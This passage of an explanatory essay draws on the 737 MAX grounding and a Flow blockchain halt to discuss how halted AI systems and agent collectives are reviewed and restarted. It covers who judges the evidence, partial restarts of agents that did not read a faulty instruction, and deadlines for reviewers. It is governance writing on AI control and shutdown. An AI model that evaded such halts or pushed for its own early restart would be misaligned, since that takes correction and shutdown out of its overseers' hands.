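The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example of this approach. After two crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March, without waiting to establish the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, so the fleet could stop safely.

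The crashes turned out to involve flight-control software, the sensor it relied on, pilots' responses, and the regulators' approval process. Returning the aircraft to service therefore required new software, new training and a fresh review. The grounding order set no end date and did not require the accident investigations to be complete before the aircraft returned. On 18 November 2020, after 20 months, the FAA lifted the order and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

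An evidence rule doesn't settle who judges the evidence. The FAA had certified the aircraft before it ordered the grounding and approved the return, so it was partly reviewing its own mistake. It was also the last of the main regulators to ground the plane. A separate reviewer would have had less reason to defend the certification but might have known less about the aircraft. In AI, the developer usually knows the most and also has the most to gain from a restart. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic built the new filter but the government checked it.

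A restart can be partial. Each 737 MAX could fly again as soon as it had the required corrections, without waiting for the rest of the fleet. After thieves created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain in December 2025, validators halted the network, then restarted it with only 1,060 accounts still restricted, fewer than one in 10,000. If logs showed which agents had read a faulty instruction, the operators of an agent collective could keep those agents stopped and restart the rest.

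If a restart requires evidence, reviewers can keep delaying it by asking for more. Giving the reviewers a deadline would work better than letting the halt expire. They might have three days to approve the restart or say exactly what evidence is missing. If they did neither, the decision would pass to another body while the agents stayed stopped.
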